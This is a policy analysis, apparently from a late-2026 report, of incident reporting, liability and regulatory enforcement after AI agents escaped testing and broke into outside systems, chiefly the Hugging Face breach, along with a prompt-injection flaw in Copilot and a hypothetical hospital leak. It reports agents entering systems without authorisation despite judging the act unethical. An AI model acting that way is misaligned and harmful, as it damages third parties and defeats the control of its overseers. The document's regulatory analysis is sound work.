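The Medicare intrusion was one of many cases that came to light after July. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of cases across the leading developers.

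A count of AI security incidents means little until someone defines an incident. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but it found that they had reached only public information. The same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Ortutay records both in the Associated Press's timeline. Without a definition, unexpected use of a public website, a failed attack and a successful attack might each count as one incident.

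The size of the figure is at least plausible. Anthropic's three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs are a rate of one in 47,000, which would produce about 21,000 break-ins in a billion runs. Most runs involve no hacking task, so the true rate should be much lower, but minor misbehaviour is presumably far more common than break-ins.

Suppose a regulator received 30,000 short reports in a year and spent half an hour reading each. It would need ten full-time staff, each working 1,500 hours a year, just to read the reports without investigating any of them. If developers instead grouped the events by cause and sent 200 reports, one person could spend a full working day on each.

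Grouping reports by cause would also make them more useful. The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google became public separately, on 30 July, 5 August and 18 September, and Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal asked. All three companies had been using the same security startup, Irregular, to run the tests. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. An official with all three reports could have noticed that Irregular was involved each time and asked it to check its other clients' tests.

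Reports also need to include the number of runs searched. Ten escapes in a thousand runs would be alarming, but ten in a billion might be tolerable if the behaviour were harmless. If developers reported this number and their search method, a regulator could tell whether a rising count meant worse models, more use or more thorough searching.

People outside the developers also see incidents. Hugging Face, Transluce and a newspaper each uncovered something before a developer announced it, or without any announcement. California lets members of the public report incidents too. Its emergency office must review developers' reports but may ignore the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law.

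### Catalogues of flaws

Software security has had a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, since 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a number. The US nonprofit MITRE runs the system with federal money, and several hundred authorised organisations assign the numbers. Each entry describes the flaw and lists the product and versions affected. Others add a severity score from 0 to 10. A hospital's IT staff, for example, can then check the catalogue against a list of their own software and install the fixes they need.

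Some AI flaws fit this system well. In 2025 researchers found that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711. It was in a single product, which Microsoft could repair on its own servers.

The model's underlying tendency to obey hidden text is much harder to catalogue. No faulty line of code causes it. An attack may work in one attempt out of 100, and there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether that counts as a defect. The affected version may be impossible to identify, because developers update hosted models often and sometimes without notice. The same wording may also work on models from several companies, each of which would need its own entry. Further training may make the attack less likely to succeed, but it seldom removes the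 problem, so the catalogue could not list a repair for users to install.

A researcher who finds such a flaw can report it in several places, but none covers every kind of problem. Most large developers have an address for security reports and pay rewards for ordinary software bugs. Some, including Anthropic, also pay for certain jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but each company decides which problems it will accept. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, collects cases of harm mainly from news reports, so it contains few unexploited flaws. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes how attacks on AI work but doesn't track which current products are exposed.

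Flaws that affect many developers need a coordinator who can warn all of them privately before anyone publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for software. In April 2025 it issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, so the approach can extend to model behaviour. A permanent channel would need a way to describe a flaw without a version number. The description could state the models tested, the date, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage the attack could do in a typical product.

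For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research groups to rank possible improvements in AI security. Systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group, and three of the paper's authors work for Irregular.

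### How broad the triggers should be

The case for narrow triggers is that officials can receive more reports than they can handle. This happened with software vulnerabilities in 2024, when NIST fell behind on adding severity scores and other details to CVE entries and built up a backlog of many thousands. A state emergency office with few AI specialists would probably cope worse. Serious cases could sit unread among trivial ones, and the developer could still say it had told the government.

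Broad triggers may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion because it chose to search its old records. If every discovery leads to a report, a subpoena and bad publicity, a less scrupulous company might search less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for these checks, so that companies cannot avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

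Narrow triggers have a worse record so far, though. California's definition missed the most instructive AI security incident of 2026, the Hugging Face breach. The state's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed every year, starting on 1 January 2027, but it reads the definition as excluding the breach. A regulator that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn little beyond what the press already reports.

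Arnold and Llerena propose requiring shorter reports where the trigger is broader. A wide range of surprising events would require only a brief notice, and officials could ask for more if a notice worried them. Only the most serious events would require a long report from the start. They also think most cases, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could wait for a periodic report so that engineers can focus on repairs first.

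The Medicare case suggests being stricter than that when an agent gets into somebody else's systems, because the victim may have a vulnerability to fix before the end of the quarter. A workable rule could require the company to notify both the victim and the regulator within 72 hours whenever an agent enters an outside system, or someone copies a model's weights, without permission. Engineers can recognise both events without first deciding whether the model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased. Failed attempts and odd behaviour inside the company's own network could go into a quarterly summary, grouped by cause and with the number of runs searched.

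Congress is considering a similar measure, the FRONTIER Act, which has four reporting triggers, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That suspicion is reasonable for expensive duties such as audits, but a one-page notice would be very little burden for a rival.

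## Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

Officials who learn of an incident still have to work out who was responsible for preventing it. This is simple when a developer's own agent escapes during a test, because the developer built the model and set up and ran the test. But most AI products pass through several firms before reaching users, and any of those firms may have made the mistake that let an attacker in.

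The duties to prevent a failure, to report and repair it, and to pay for the harm are separate and can fall on different firms. An airline, for example, may have to compensate passengers injured in an engine fire even if the engine's manufacturer caused it, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The AI Act deals with prevention and reporting but leaves payment to liability law and to the contracts between firms.

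### Roles under the AI Act

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models also have the security and systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

A software firm that builds a developer's model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system. The developer keeps the duties for the model and the firm takes on those for the system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU and the firm sells the product there anyway, the firm takes on the model duties too.

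The provider of a high-risk system must meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. Its deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties have not started yet. They cover only high-risk systems, and the Act contains almost no security requirements for other systems.

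A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same happens if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*. A hospital that buys an ordinary AI office assistant and uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first would therefore have to meet Article 15 for software it did not build or test.

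The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and hand over necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* notes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. Software firms therefore have a good reason to put such an exclusion in their terms, even if they expect customers to ignore it.

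The EU AI Act does not settle who must comply when a firm retrains somebody else's general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* filled this gap in July 2025. A firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

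Few firms will reach that threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), another firm would have to retrain it on more than 5 trillion to become its provider. A software firm adapting the model to medical language might use 100 million, 50,000 times fewer.

Most small changes are harmless, so a high threshold spares many firms pointless paperwork. But it is a poor measure of security risk, because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. A firm that did this would still be responsible for its own product but would take on none of the duties for the model.

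### A leak at a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads incoming letters, finds patients' records and drafts replies. A software firm built the assistant on another company's model, which runs on that company's servers. An outsider sends a referral letter containing hidden text, and the assistant emails the outsider 3,000 patients' records.

All three firms could have made the leak less likely. The developer could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions better, the software firm could have required a person's approval before any record left the hospital, and the hospital could have blocked email to unknown addresses.

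The AI Act requires little of this. An assistant that only finds records and drafts letters is probably not high-risk, so neither Article 15 nor the deployer's duties would apply. The developer must describe the model's limits, but the Act sets no minimum standard for resisting prompt injection.

The strongest duty in Europe comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires security "appropriate to the risk" both from the hospital, which decides how to use the records, and from the software firm, which handles them on the hospital's behalf. The developer has the same duty if its servers process the records for the software firm.

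The hospital must report the leak to the data protection authority within days and warn patients if the risk to them is high. If the software firm discovers the leak first, it must tell the hospital. The hospital can turn off outgoing email within minutes, and the software firm can send all its customers an update that adds an approval step. Retraining the model would take the developer much longer.

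Data protection law does not require the hospital to tell the developer that the attack worked. Another firm's assistant built on the same model may have the same weakness, and its customers could remain exposed because the developer never heard about the first leak.

Patients can claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. If several firms share responsibility, a patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and that firm can recover the others' shares. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation controlling the data must prove its security was appropriate. A patient therefore doesn't have to work out why the assistant obeyed the letter. At €500 each, 3,000 patients would receive a total of €1.5 million.

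| Firm | Prevention | Reporting and repair | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model's limits; protects any records it processes | Reports leaks it finds to the software firm; can retrain the model | Owes patients compensation if it broke its own data protection duties |
| Software firm | Protects the records; chooses the assistant's tools and default settings | Reports leaks to the hospital; can update the product for all customers | Owes patients compensation if it broke its own data protection duties |
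| Hospital | Protects the records; decides what the assistant can reach | Reports to the authority and, if the risk is high, to patients; can switch the assistant off | Owes patients compensation unless it proves it was not at fault |

### A free model and an assistant with too much access

Now suppose the software firm downloads an open model, one whose weights anybody can copy, and runs it on its own servers. The developer never receives the records and has no data protection duties for them. It also can't see the attack, update the firm's copy or shut it down. Only the software firm and the hospital now have any practical means of prevention or repair.

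The developer's duties under the AI Act may shrink as well. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from some documentation rules unless the developer makes money from them or they pose systemic risk. The software firm may therefore get less information about a model for which it is more responsible. If the hospital's own engineers built the assistant from the open model, the hospital would be both provider and deployer.

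In another version of the case, the software firm recommends giving the assistant access to one ward's records, but the hospital connects it through an administrator's account. The assistant needed only 40 records but can read 400,000. The same letter can therefore do far more damage, even though the model is no easier to fool. The hospital would have trouble defending this choice as appropriate security, and the software firm could point to its recommendation.

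The software firm would have a weaker defence if its installer asked for administrator access by default, or if the product barely worked without it. Investigators would need to know who chose each permission and what warnings that person saw, and they can't learn either by testing the model. Cameron argues in *The five-day gap* for governing the whole system through which a model can act, and the permissions case supports this view.

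### Who pays under EU liability law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by carelessness with AI systems. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a firm had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

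The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and new product rules made a further law unnecessary. Without the directive, negligence claims depend on the laws of the 27 member states, and a claimant may have to prove exactly how a developer's choices led to the harm.

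The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers remain liable when a hacker exploits the defect, and they can't exclude their liability to an injured person by contract.

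However, the Product Liability Directive would barely help the hospital's patients. It covers death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not the copying of records or a breach of privacy alone. A patient whose distress became a medically recognised illness might have a successful claim.

The outcome would be different if the hidden text had made the assistant change a dose and a patient had fallen ill, because the patient could then sue the software firm, and also the developer if the model was a defective component. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 25 value chain responsibilities guide* notes that the developer's liability does not depend on who counts as the provider under the AI Act. If the model was free software supplied outside any commercial activity, the patient could sue only the software firm that built it into the product.

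Nor would the directive help a company in Hugging Face's position, because only individuals can claim under it.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

US lawsuits against AI companies would most likely depend on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The claimant would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The article adds that foreseeability will be easier to argue as break-ins become more frequent. A developer whose test agent escaped in early 2026 could have argued that nobody expected it to attack another company, but that argument has been much weaker since July.

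A victim who proves negligence may still not receive compensation. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of rebuilding servers. The federal health privacy law sets security and notification duties for hospitals and their contractors, but it gives patients no right to sue, so patients must rely on state law.

US product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect without proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses the question through *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design. The court decided only that the case could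 continue, and the case concerned a death, so the ruling offers little help to people whose records have leaked.

### How contracts move the cost

Business software contracts often cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the leak costs the hospital €5 million in compensation, lawyers and repairs. The hospital pays the software firm €200,000 a year, and the software firm pays the developer €50,000 a year. If both contracts cap liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover €200,000 from the software firm, which can recover €50,000 of that from the developer.

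| Firm | Final share of the cost | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | €4.8 million | 96% |
| Software firm | €150,000 | 3% |
| Model developer | €50,000 | 1% |

In this example, the developer has the least financial reason to improve the model, even though its improvements would protect every product built on it. A large hospital group could negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, but a small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms.

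Contracts between firms don't bind patients, who can still claim compensation from whichever firm the law makes responsible. They also do little to change a firm's duties to a regulator. Article 25 of the EU AI Act expressly allows a contract to allocate duties differently when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, but not when the firm changes the system or its purpose.

Liability also gives a firm less reason to be careful once the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. A software firm with €2 million in assets and no insurance loses the same amount whether the claim is €5 million or €50 million. Large developers can face the same problem. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits, cites a share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might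 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability can't replace rules on prevention for harm on that scale.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

By early December 2026, at least three lawsuits in San Francisco had cited the breach, none of them filed by Hugging Face.

| Filed in 2026 | Claimant | Defendants | Main legal basis | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | OpenAI | Unfair competition, including breach of the state's computer-crime law | Court order restricting OpenAI's practices |
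| Mid-November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court order |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court order, penalties, and repayment of losses and profits |

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued OpenAI because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages. LASST owns none of the computers involved, so it sued under the state's unfair competition law and had to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case, which gives this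 part of the claim some legal support.

The nonprofits' suits could change how developers test models, but neither asks a court to decide what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants OpenAI to restore money that individuals and organisations lost. Victims could receive some payment as a result, depending on what the state can prove.

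### Why computer-crime laws fit agents badly

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act imposes criminal and civil liability on people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation (Alston & Bird, 2026). A human who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have broken this law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Staff meant the agents to attack simulated targets.

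According to LASST's complaint, some agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. But a model is not a legal person, and courts have no established way to treat its reasoning as the company's intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) therefore treats the company's exposure under the federal law as an open question.

British law has a similar gap. A person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. How this applies to the operator of an autonomous agent is untested, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

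These laws work better in the hospital case, because the outsider who wrote the hidden text intended to obtain the records and knew the hospital had not agreed. Police may never find that person, but if they do, prosecutors can use existing law.

LASST tries to fill the gap in the OpenAI case with evidence about employees. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The June and July alerts support this argument, because some staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service. But wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects, so LASST would have to show that somebody suspected the agents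 would enter outside systems.

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". That law refers to harm to the claimant, and the agents did not hack LASST. It also only removes a defence, so a claimant under the computer-crime law still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

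The attorney general's case depends less on intent. The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the protections they needed (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither allegation requires proof that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

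Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

Under British bribery law, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Lawmakers could adapt this rule to make a company liable when its AI agent does something that would be a crime for a human, unless the company proves that its containment was reasonable. The company holds the logs and knows how it set up the test, so it can provide the evidence more easily than the victim can. However, no agreed containment standard exists, so judges would have to decide what was reasonable after each escape.

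### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing AI risks and who is vulnerable to them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

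The experts considered 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems. Apart from a general question about their main concerns, they rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They scored seven groups, including developers, deployers, users and governments, from 1 to 5 for responsibility and for vulnerability. A result counted as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly.

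For nearly all the risks, the median responsibility score for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, scored similarly. Deployers had moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Affected people who may never use the AI themselves, such as the hospital's patients, mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. One expert wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

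Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this pattern, where those who can reduce a risk have too little reason to do so because others suffer the harm. Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that spends more on protecting its weights pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. The hospital's contracts have a similar effect.

The study supports placing heavy duties on developers, but it doesn't show how to divide them. Experts gave a single score for responsibility, which the study defined as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. An expert could have given developers a 5 because they are best able to prevent a leak, without thinking they should compensate patients for it. Experts were also not asked which protective measures work.

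The panel may not represent experts as a whole. Some members put themselves forward, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the results. As a bank, it is more likely to deploy AI than to develop general-purpose models. The survey ended before the 2026 break-ins, which might have changed some answers.

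### Developers, deployers or both

Developers know how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests, and only they can change a model that runs on their servers. One improvement can protect thousands of customers. Regulators would also find it easier to supervise ten developers than every hospital, bank and school that uses their models. No deployer is involved when weights are stolen or a model escapes during testing, so only the developer can sensibly be responsible for preventing these incidents.

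A developer knows much less about how customers use its model. It can't tell whether an assistant has access to 40 records or 400,000, or whether a nurse checks each message before it is sent. If it had to pay for every misuse, it might forbid medical uses or charge more than small clinics could afford. Customers who were guaranteed compensation might also take less care with permissions.

Deployers have this local knowledge, and can often reduce the damage easily by restricting access. But a small clinic can't measure how often a model follows instructions in hidden text, and may not know the risk exists. If the law put the whole duty on deployers, thousands of them would have to repeat tests that the developer could run once, and many would do them badly.

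The software firm between the model developer and the customer may be best placed to limit prompt injection, but the debate often leaves it out. The firm chooses which tools the assistant can use, sets default permissions and can add approval steps for every customer. In the original hospital case, it could have stopped the leak without changing the model or relying on each hospital's IT staff.

Joint duties make sense because the protections work together. If the model obeys 1% of hidden instructions, the approval step misses 5% of improper messages, and the two failures are independent, one attack in 2,000 succeeds (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). Without the approval step, the model's failure rate would have to be 20 times lower to get the same result. The failures may not be fully independent, because an attacker can write a letter that misleads both the model and the person checking its messages.

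When organizations share a duty, each may assume another is handling it. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many actors belongs in practice to none. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by giving each organization a specific task that an inspector can check. The developer could publish how often its model follows hidden instructions in a common test and warn customers about new attacks. The software firm could ship the assistant with minimal permissions and an approval step, and the hospital could approve any extra access and record who allowed it. Lawmakers could also make the software firm responsible for any security task that nobody else has taken on.

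However responsibility is divided, patients should be able to claim the full amount from any firm that shares the blame, as they can under the GDPR, because they can't see which protection failed. The firms have the logs and the contracts, so they can argue about their shares afterwards. For developers to take more care as a result, lawmakers would also have to restrict the use of liability caps between firms, at least when a supplier has neglected a task the law assigned to it.

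## Investigating and penalising breaches

A public authority can investigate a break-in even if the victim never sues. By December 2026 the European Commission, several US states and a Senate subcommittee had opened inquiries into attacks by AI agents. Of these, only the Commission relies on a law written for AI. It gained the power to enforce that law on 2 August, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

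### Who enforces the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, only the European Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Article 88 lets a national authority that suspects a fault in a model ask the Commission to act, but the authority can't investigate the developer itself. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus assigned some to the AI Office.

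If the Act covered the hospital's assistant in the earlier example, a national authority would deal with the software firm, and only the AI Office could question the model's developer. Developers therefore answer to one European regulator for their models. Christoph contrasts this with data protection, where 27 national authorities enforce one law and critics have called some of them under-resourced and inconsistent. The drawback is that the national authority and the AI Office have to cooperate when a leak involves both a weak model and careless permissions.

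The AI Office also needs to hear about problems that developers don't report. In August the European Commission announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Such a firm could use that channel if it believed the model's developer had hidden a known weakness.

### Requests for information

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

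*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. This probably includes the staff messages that OpenAI's embedded assessors can't read. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most had to answer questions about copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that a smaller group of leading developers received questions about security. The Commission asked these developers how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing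 a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

In October Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

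### Access and evaluation

If documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer complies, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

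The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the servers that host it, as well as every level of access that employees have. OpenAI gives its embedded assessors much less access.

The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. From these logs, the developer could learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. But with the logs off, an intruder who stole an evaluator's password could go undetected. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log on a system the developer can't read.

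The regulator may have trouble finding outside experts. Before appointing one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have arrangements with developers, so the evaluators who know the developers' models best may not look independent enough.

### Formal proceedings and corrective measures

Opening formal proceedings is the step towards a fine, but it adds little to the Commission's investigative powers, which it can use beforehand. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January.

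Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case but can reopen it if the developer supplied misleading information.

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* deals separately with corrective measures. It lets the Commission require a developer to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. The provision does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duties. To order better containment, the Commission would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU.

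The power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act makes it easier to take a model off the market than to order a repair, though a court would probably reject a recall over a minor fault. A developer can avoid a repair order or a recall by offering commitments, such as automatically stopping an agent that gains administrator rights. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter.

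The Commission can block a model even before it opens proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This power is useful against a dangerous product, but it would have done little about OpenAI's internal model, which was never on the European market.

### Fines for conduct before August 2026

A fine requires proof that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Negligence is easier to show than the intent that computer-crime laws require. The Commission could argue that continuing the test after the June alert was negligent, but the Act may not cover the test because of the research exemption.

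The date of a breach can also be an obstacle to fining a company. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July all happened before then. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so the companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that a poor risk assessment is a continuing failure if nobody had corrected it by 2 August.

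A misleading answer to a request sent after 2 August raises no such problem. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for other violations. The Commission may therefore find it easier to fine a company for how it answered questions about the breach than for the breach itself.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is too new to qualify.

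The Commission has plenty of time to bring a case. It can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court proceedings does not count towards these limits.

### How long a fine might take

The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million 24 months later, in December 2025. It opened a case against the shopping platform Temu in October 2024 and fined it €200 million 19 months later, on 28 May 2026 (Eunews, 2026).

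If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and works at the same speed, a fine would come between August 2028 and January 2029, more than two years after the breach. OpenAI would probably have released many newer models by then. An AI case could take longer because the AI Office has fewer staff than the platform team had and no earlier decisions to follow.

### The American inquiries

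Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve 11 categories of records, including the agents' notes to one another and any staff complaints about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that courts could penalise the company for losing evidence, and told it to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely. The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI could ignore the demand to stop, though it would risk a lawsuit.

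Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents. One of its 16 requests is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those employees could be valuable witnesses. But although Alabama had joined the other states in demanding protection for whistleblowers, its request may make staff less willing to raise concerns in writing, because the state could later obtain their names.

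Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. He sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He objected to redactions in OpenAI's technical report and accused the company of giving the outside reviewers too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The subcommittee can publish evidence, question executives in public and propose laws, but it can't fine a company or order it to change its tests.

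| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack on Hugging Face ended | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 20 | AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 3 August | 21 | 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 10 August | 28 | EU's procedural rules take effect |
| 20 August | 38 | Alabama issues its subpoena |
| 26 August | 44 | MLex reports the Commission's first requests for information |
| Early September | About 55 | California announces an investigation; Hawley opens the Senate inquiry |
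| 30 September | 79 | California serves its subpoena |
| 12 October | 91 | News reports that Virkkunen has confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | 126 | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | 144 | Commission is still assessing the replies |

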